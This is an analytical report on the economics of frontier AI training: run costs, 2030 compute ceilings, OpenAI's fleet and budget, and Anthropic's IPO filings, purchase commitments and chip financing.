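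Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say where one run ends and another begins. A developer can pre-train a model once, then post-train it differently for several products. Denain and Wu count the shared pre-training only once. A large model can also generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the large model's training.

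The apparent cost of a run depends on how much research is counted as part of it, and that choice can change the figure by as much as the tenfold rise in question. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs and about $5 billion on research compute as a whole. Treating all that research as one long effort to produce a model would make the reported cost ten times higher, with no change in what OpenAI spent.

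FLOP have become a less reliable guide to cost as well. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which they do less efficiently than pre-training. For their main estimates, Denain and Wu assume 5–20% of peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training, so the same number of operations costs roughly twice as much. But chips that generate separate attempts don't have to exchange results constantly, so a developer can more easily spread this part of a run over distant sites. One member of the GPT-4.5 team expected 10 million chips to eventually work on a single learning system, though not all of its parts would be in contact with each other.

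### The ceilings for 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI looked at four possible limits on a run in 2030: power, chips, data, and the delay in moving results between chips. It assumed the run would last two to nine months.

| Limit | What could be available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
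| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay between chips | 290–440 millionths of a second per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would limit developers first, then chips. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's run and 400 times Grok 4's. If chips improve 1.49× a year for four more years, a dollar will buy about five times as many operations, so the run would cost around 80 times as much as Grok 4's, or $40 billion. Technology therefore seems to allow almost a hundredfold rise in spending by 2030. The $5 billion run is below every ceiling in the table, even at today's chip prices.

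These ceilings depend on a very large increase in the share of compute used for one run. For power, Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would control about a third of American AI data-centre capacity and initially use 80% of it for a single run, or 26% of the total. A run on 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 would have used 0.6% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also did not address whether anyone would pay for a run that big.

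Construction has made the lower end of the power estimates look cautious. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre in November 2026, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In 100 days at 30% of peak speed, it could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as many as Grok 4 took, so one existing site can almost handle a run ten times the size of Grok 4's. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027. Over nine months, that would be about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, four times the power study's lower estimate for one site in 2030 but only a fifth of its estimate of a feasible run.

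The outlook for data has also changed. The study left out AI-generated text because the evidence for it was mixed, but models now learn much of what they know through reinforcement learning, by practising on problems with checkable answers. Developers have to design those problems, and Epoch AI says a shortage of good ones could limit post-training. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI, while training compute is rising 5× a year. Runs can keep growing at that rate for long only if they use a rising share of the world's chips.

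### DeepSeek and the case for small budgets

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million in rented chip time. Many people concluded that American laboratories were wasting their money, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply.

DeepSeek's model cost little to train, but not far from what earlier trends would suggest. GPT-4 cost perhaps $80 million at rental prices in 2022. If chips improve 1.49× a year and algorithms 2× to 3×, training a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost between $2 million and $6 million by late 2024. DeepSeek did well, since its model was better than the original GPT-4. But training to a fixed standard had been getting cheaper for years, and developers had used the savings to aim for better models while the largest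 runs grew more expensive.

DeepSeek's figure also left out the experiments that came before the final run. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can avoid some of that cost by reading what others publish, training on the output of their models, or learning that something is possible. If so, followers should use a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share, more than twice OpenAI's, fits this pattern. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's and does not clearly fit. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

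The best model need not come from the biggest training run. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. But laboratories didn't cut their budgets, and they can find good uses for more money without putting it into one run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion in the year it released GPT-5 after a smaller final run.

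Cheap copying threatens the financial return on a large run more than the run's usefulness. If a rival can offer a similar model for a small fraction of the price, a laboratory that spends $5 billion on a run has to earn the money back before the rival does so.

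## OpenAI's compute, and how much of it one run could take

OpenAI rents almost all its chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It is the only leading laboratory to have disclosed how its capacity has grown, and it measures that capacity by the electrical power of the data centres it rents. Epoch AI has converted those figures into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
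|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 1,900 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 1,550 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 1,090 |

The conversion starts with a guess at which generations of Nvidia chips OpenAI was renting at each date. Published specifications give the power each type of server draws and the speed of its chips, so total power can be converted into a number of chips and then into H100-equivalents. The last column falls because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. By the end of 2025, most of OpenAI's computing capacity came from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Because of these efficiency gains, capacity roughly quadrupled each year while power tripled.

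Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI counted only the power drawn by computing equipment. If OpenAI counted the whole building's power, the true number could be up to 30% lower.

OpenAI's spending gives a rough check on these fleet estimates. The $16 billion it reportedly paid for compute in 2025 would rent about 910,000 H100s for the whole year at $2 an hour. That is close to the average of about 900,000 for a fleet growing at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million. Neither number includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add another 25%.

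### The plans for 2026 and 2027

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Outside forecasters expected it to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of that year. OpenAI internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power would grow about 2.5× a year from 2025, a little slower than before.

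Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of building and running a gigawatt of capacity for five years at $70 billion, or $14 billion a year, according to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026), a Russian report on a podcast interview. That is well above Epoch AI's figure for what a typical site costs its owner, $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, and some of the difference is presumably the cloud companies' profit. At Altman's price, a fleet that grew from 1.9 to 5.5 gigawatts during 2026, averaging 3.4, would cost about $47 billion that year, close to Brockman's figure.

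The same calculation for 2027, with growth from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts, puts compute spending at about $117 billion. OpenAI can afford that only if its sales grow very fast. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) adds that OpenAI forecasts revenue will triple from $35 billion to $105 billion. That revenue plus the cash burn would let it spend about $145 billion in 2027, leaving $28 billion for staff and everything else after paying for compute. If revenue fell 20% short of the forecast, only $7 billion would be left.

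A shortfall of that size is quite possible. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's results for the last quarter of 2026 nearly 20% below internal expectations. Its annualised revenue had hardly changed between September and the end of November. OpenAI also cut its target for new investment from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to raise it. But the company told the *Journal* that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which could cover a bad year if most of it is cash.

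OpenAI has already reduced or rearranged several commitments. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*, reports that in early 2026 it cut its planned infrastructure spending before the end of the decade from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion. It also dropped a plan to buy about half the capacity of a 230-megawatt site in Norway and put its British project on hold. But Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI will still use the Norwegian capacity, renting it through Microsoft because that is cheaper. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reports that in August Nvidia cut its initial financing guarantee for an OpenAI site in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

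The American elections of November 2026 raised a further doubt, because candidates who wanted to restrict data centres won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. The next day, OpenAI executives discussed revising the company's 2027 capacity but announced no cut, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Two days later Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said that the expansion would go ahead, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports. The sites most exposed to new restrictions will add little capacity in 2027. The Ohio campus, planned at 8 gigawatts, will open in stages through 2032, and a 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia is due to receive its first power in 2028. Later that month OpenAI also agreed to rent a further 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years from TensorWave, a cloud company, according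 to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

The long-term total has partly recovered since the cut. A company presentation from July put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, though Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that this figure may include items the $600 billion left out. Even the higher total implies a sharp slowdown. Spending tripled between 2025 and 2026, but if it starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a steady rate, it needs to grow only about 1.65× a year to total $856 billion by 2030.

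### How the budget divides

The best breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is for 2024. Epoch AI assembled it from figures that OpenAI had shown investors and that journalists later reported. The figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would mean OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024. The total is then about $5 billion for training and research together, and $2 billion for inference.

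Final training runs took about $500 million of this. Most of that went to GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained on 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a central estimate of about $400 million. GPT-4o, which far more people used, probably cost around $40 million to train.

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Approximate spending | Share |
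|---|---|---|
| Experiments, artificial data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Final runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Inference | $2 billion | 29% |

The guess about amortisation has little effect on the estimate. Final runs would be 12% of research compute if the $1 billion needed no adjustment, and 7% if OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years. The investor figures also included forecasts for the last three months of 2024. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

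In 2025 OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion each on research compute and inference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. There is no comparable breakdown for 2026. If research again takes half of OpenAI's compute spending, it will get $25 billion, and final training runs would get about $2.5 billion if their share is the same as in 2024.

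### How large a run the budget allows

OpenAI could have trained a much larger model than GPT-4.5 without raising more money. A run five times as expensive would have cost $2 billion. To pay for it from the research budget, OpenAI would have had to cut its other research compute by a little over a third.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips for a similar increase. A training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, needs about 195,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed. That many chips made up 11% of OpenAI's fleet. Half the fleet could have done 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, four and a half times as many as Grok 4 took. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026, half of it could do 18 times as many FLOP in 100 days as Grok 4 took.

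The following table shows how much of a year's compute budget a larger run would take. It assumes that OpenAI's spending grows steadily and reaches the $856 billion in its July presentation.

| Year | Compute budget | Share taken by a $5 billion run | Share taken by a $50 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | 10% | 100% |
| 2027 | $82 billion | 6% | 61% |
| 2028 | $135 billion | 4% | 37% |
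| 2029 | $223 billion | 2% | 22% |
| 2030 | $366 billion | 1% | 14% |

OpenAI can already afford a run ten times as expensive as Grok 4's, which cost about $500 million. A run a hundred times as expensive isn't possible in 2026 or 2027, because OpenAI also has to serve customers and run experiments. It may become possible around 2029, if investors and customers provide the money in OpenAI's plan and OpenAI can connect enough of its chips, which are spread across many sites owned by different companies.

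### What a larger run would displace

A laboratory with room for a tenfold larger run may still prefer to use its chips for something else, mainly the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, which is a rough estimate, a fivefold larger run is worth about a year and a half of algorithmic progress. A better algorithm also improves every later model, including the small ones that most customers use, whereas a larger run improves one model. Epoch AI gave a shortage of compute for experiments as one reason for GPT-5's smaller final run.

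Compute that serves customers is harder to divert to training because it brings in revenue. If half of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget goes to inference, that $25 billion supports about $35 billion of revenue. Moving $5 billion of it to a training run would reduce revenue by around $7 billion if revenue fell in proportion. The loss could be smaller, since OpenAI could limit free users before paying ones. But OpenAI needs new investors, and it would find it hard to explain to them why it was turning customers away.

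Running AI systems that do research is a newer use for the chips. In the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI had spent about $10 million of compute on one mathematical problem and hundreds of millions on its mathematical research as a whole. At $2 an hour, $10 million rents about 570 H100s for a year. The whole programme cost about as much as one of the largest known training runs. Altman expects its methods to work for AI research too. If they do, a laboratory with $500 million could spend it on either training a model or working on around 50 AI research problems of that size.

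*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how a leading laboratory would divide its chips as AI took over its research. The forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast during 2027.

| Use of the laboratory's compute | 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Generating artificial data | 20% | 22% |
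| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |

Dean keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers low because they would soon produce more ideas than the laboratory could test. Compute for experiments would then limit progress, so chips shift to experiments from both training runs and customers. Training compute still grows about thirtyfold because the laboratory's total grows about sixtyfold.

Dean calls these shares a best guess, and the starting shares look wrong. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024, final runs took far less than 40% and research took far more than 4%, although some of what Epoch AI counts as research may be training runs that led to no release. The direction of the change is more believable, because during the crossing period a laboratory would have many AI systems working as additional researchers, and all of them would need chips.

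A laboratory might instead choose a larger run because it could produce a better AI researcher, which would make all the experiments more useful. The laboratory could quickly put half its chips into one run for a few months, without waiting for a new building, and then return them to experiments. In the last few years, laboratories seem to have usually seen better uses for their compute, but AI could not yet do much of the research.

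### OpenAI's share of the world's compute

A lab can also make its runs larger by getting a bigger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used around 10–15% of those in operation at the end of 2025. The estimate is a range partly because nobody outside the industry knows how long it takes to put new chips into operation. If the delay is three months, Epoch AI counts about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and OpenAI's share is 11%. If it is six months, the count is about 12 million and the share is 15%. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20%. Much of the rest went to other developers, to image, video and biology models, and to the systems that choose ads and posts for people's feeds.

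If a laboratory's compute grows faster than the world's, its share after *t* years is

> share = starting share × (laboratory growth ÷ world growth)^t

In Epoch AI's illustration, combined compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, so the joint share grows by a third each year. Starting at 20%, it would double in 2.4 years and reach 80% in 4.8 years.

The share of OpenAI's chips used by one run and OpenAI's share of the world's chips could both rise, and the effects would multiply. At the end of 2025, a run the size of Grok 4's would have used 11% of OpenAI's chips, or 1.2% of the world's. If OpenAI gave one run 50% of its chips and also doubled its share of world compute, that run would use about 11% of the world's chips, roughly nine times as much. A 100-day run at that scale would use 3% of the world's capacity for the year, below the 10% limit in Davidson's model. A developer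 would probably meet objections from its own researchers and customers well before reaching that limit.

### When the share can rise no further

Once the leading laboratories hold most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. For it to keep growing 4× a year while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, world spending on chips would have to grow about 2.7× a year (4 ÷ 1.49). If performance per dollar improved only 1.3× a year, the older trend that Epoch AI used in May 2026, spending would have to grow 3.1× a year.

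If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and grows 2.7× a year, it would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, when it would pass Davidson's ceiling of 10% of world output.

Compute would keep growing without such an increase, though more slowly. Suppose world compute has just tripled, so that two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If spending then stays flat but buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the total grows 2× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third, ignoring old chips that wear out. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If that continued, compute would grow about 2.5× a year, and spending on the largest run could rise tenfold in a little over four years without the run taking a larger share of compute.

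The date when the share can grow no further depends heavily on small differences in growth rates. The next table starts from a share of 20%, as Epoch AI does. Its lower growth rate for the laboratories, 3.3×, follows from OpenAI's forecast of about 12 gigawatts for 2027 if OpenAI's chips keep getting more efficient. Its lower rate for the world, 2.5×, follows from 70% growth in spending.

| Laboratories' growth per year | World growth per year | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% |
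|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3.3× | 3× | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| 3.3× | 2.5× | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The end could come sooner than Epoch AI's five years if other developers' compute grows as fast as OpenAI's. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of all those in operation. If all five quadrupled their compute each year while the world tripled its own, they would reach 80% in about two and a half years. Dean's forecast gave the leading company 9% of the world's compute around the end of 2025, a little below OpenAI's actual share, which suggests that chips may be concentrating faster than people expected.

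But other companies hold many of the remaining chips under long contracts. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent an existing xAI data centre and part of another. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for them. That pressure may have eased since then. In December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

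For OpenAI, money now looks like the tighter limit. If its spending grows 1.65× a year, as the July plan implies, and each dollar buys 1.49× as much compute every year, its compute grows about 2.5× a year. The world's compute would grow about as fast if the cloud companies keep raising their spending by 70% a year, so OpenAI's share would stay near its present level. Its largest run could then grow faster than its total compute only by taking chips from its experiments and customers.

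## Anthropic's revenue, debt and purchase commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its accounts, whereas most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks and testimony. A company must file its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the American public, and Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the accounts to the end of September. The shares began trading on 19 November.

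### Revenue and compute spending in 2026

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 | $0.6 billion loss |

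Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, according to amended accounts quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its compute spending was $433 million in 2023. For 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* put it at $7.3 billion, as quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, and Epoch AI's estimate was $6.8 billion. In the first nine months of 2026 it was close to $19 billion, which was $14.4 billion more than in the same months of 2025. Some outlets report that increase as the total.

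Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter partly because it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other cause it named, which matters more for the growth of compute, was renting $5.0 billion of computing capacity at short notice, about half the quarter's total. Anthropic paid significantly more for this than for similar capacity under long contracts, so some of the rise in compute spending reflects higher prices rather than more compute.

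Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. About $94 billion of this was an accounting charge on notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record that increase as a loss.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took $2.4 billion, and free access to Claude took at most $0.6 billion. At least $5.9 billion, or two-thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was about half.

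Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training and research. If two-thirds of its third-quarter compute went to the two combined, they took about $6.6 billion. A $5 billion training run, ten times as expensive as Grok 4's, would use about ten weeks of that budget.

### Revenue as a motive and a source of funds

Anthropic has to keep training new models to keep its current sales. Grandhi (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue. About 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them have no long-term contract, so they can leave as soon as a rival has a better model.

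Meeting the need for new models doesn't always require larger training runs. In September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A saving like that can also win customers, and it may come from better algorithms instead of more chips.

Anthropic's sales already pay for its research. In the first half of 2026, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. That left about $10.7 billion to cover $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal use, plus staff and other costs. By November it reported annualized revenue of $81 billion (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). If it still keeps 66 cents of each dollar, it has about $53 billion a year for everything else. A $5 billion training run would take less than a tenth of that, and a $50 billion run would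 take nearly all of it.

Investors have supplied even more money than customers. By the end of June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion. The share sale in November was the largest on record, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's part of the proceeds at about $79.4 billion. A private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The September balance and the proceeds of both sales total about $237 billion before fees. All six companies in the private sale make or sell AI chips or computing capacity, so some of their money will come back to them as payment.

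### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By the end of September, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and the buildings and equipment that support it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives a total of $900.9 billion from the 10 November version of the prospectus, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

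| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $380 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $450 billion | about $30 billion |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute. Its promised payments are most demanding from late 2027 to the end of 2030, when they will average almost three times that amount a year.

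Earlier press reports gave lower totals. Reuters reported $518 billion in September, based on a confidential draft, and the *New York Times* counted up to $807 billion in October by including deals whose cost depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that the November total of $895.4 billion excludes arrangements with no fixed price, under which Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion.

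Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these commitments. The terms of its largest deals come mainly from the September draft, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes it, but the amounts for Google and SpaceX are more recent.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | about $121 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No. It must pay any shortfall in its spending |
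| Amazon (cloud) | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| Microsoft (cloud) | $31 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161 billion | Five-year leases for at least part | Only after a default |
| SpaceX (Nvidia chips) | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, from 2027, at 90 days' notice |

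Anthropic told investors that about 80% of the $518 billion was binding or payable whether or not it used the capacity. That 80% consists of the draft's amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which total $414 billion.

The SpaceX deal is by far the most flexible, because Anthropic can drop the capacity within months if sales disappoint. SpaceX owns xAI, whose data centres Anthropic began renting earlier in 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December. That is about $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's total yearly compute spending at its third-quarter rate.

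### The $34.5 billion loan for Google's chips

Anthropic can use equipment without having its full price in cash. In early 2026 it arranged to use more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom produces. Epoch AI traced how outside investors came to pay for the chips.

Anthropic first agreed to lease racks of chips for five years. A company created solely for this deal, AI XPV Platform, then borrowed $34.5 billion from investors led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo. AI XPV Platform buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the lease payments to cover the interest and repay the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

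The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

AI XPV Platform issued three classes of debt.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
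| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on their debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left of the proceeds.

If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $14 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive the full $14 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the $16 billion they were still owed. The B lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

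The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, the lower rate saves Anthropic $660 million a year. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that saving, since the A2 lenders are also repaid first. Broadcom gives the guarantee because it can then sell more chips without supplying the $30 billion itself.

### The five data centres

Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and provide the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

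At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease there and starts paying as TeraWulf finishes each building. If Fluidstack fails to pay, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's support starts only when each lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. Epoch AI thinks the risk of delay partly explains why the interest rate is still high.

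The two sets of loans total almost $50 billion. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic said it would invest about the same amount in American computing infrastructure. Lenders agreed to much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

### Whether lenders will pay for larger runs

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading laboratories' compute, provided that suppliers with stronger finances were willing to bear part of the risk.

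A typical one-gigawatt site could handle a $5 billion training run in nine months, and Anthropic has already financed a site's worth of chips. A run costing ten times as much, $50 billion, would need nearly nine such sites over the same period. Those sites would cost about $330 billion, almost seven times the loans that Epoch AI traced. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and others by 2028, which would be more than enough for a run of that size. But at the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost nearly $700 billion, and Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $580 billion if it kept the same terms.

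UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal that a group of banks and Blackstone agreed to in October for more Broadcom equipment. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will make up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. With $60 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Broadcom's largest possible payment is about $43 billion, or 68% of the deal, compared with 84% for the first loan, so the lenders are bearing more of the risk themselves.

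Broadcom still has up to $72 billion at stake in the two deals. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can also issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom to cover its lease payments. In a bad year, Broadcom could be lending Anthropic the money to rent equipment while also guaranteeing the loans on that equipment. The interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, which is when it most needs the money.

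The guarantees shift the cost of a default without reducing the total. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warned that they may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Anthropic would be most likely to default after a general fall in demand for AI. Used chips would then sell for little, making the guarantee expensive just as Broadcom was selling fewer new ones. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. Google, which supports the data centres, has also borrowed heavily.

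### Ordering a year or more ahead

Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, so it has to guess how many customers it will have. Small errors in the growth rate become large errors in the order. The ratio of expected to actual revenue is

> (expected yearly growth ÷ actual yearly growth)^years of notice

Suppose Anthropic expects its annualized revenue of $81 billion to triple each year, and it orders compute 15 months ahead. It would expect revenue of $320 billion a year by then and order compute costing half of that, $160 billion a year.

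| Actual growth in demand per year | Revenue pace that demand would support after 15 months | Compute bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | $134 billion | 119% |
| 2× | $193 billion | 83% |
| 3× | $320 billion | 50% |
| 4× | $458 billion | 35%, if there were enough chips |

Even if Anthropic's revenue doubled every year, which would be exceptional for any large company, only 17% of it would be left for staff and everything else. If demand quadrupled instead, Anthropic would have to turn customers away, take chips from research or rent more at short notice. It rented at short notice in the third quarter, paying extra for $5.0 billion of capacity.

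If Anthropic orders more chips than it turns out to need, a bigger training run could become more attractive for a while. Anthropic would have to pay for the chips anyway, so using the spare ones for training would cost little beyond electricity. This holds only while Anthropic can afford the chips, and a laboratory with disappointing sales would struggle to finance the next, larger order.

### Two readings of the third quarter

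Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and rose 47% in the third. The newsletter Understanding AI considers two possibilities. The slowdown may be brief, and revenue could soon grow past the company's purchase commitments, or demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be close to saturation.

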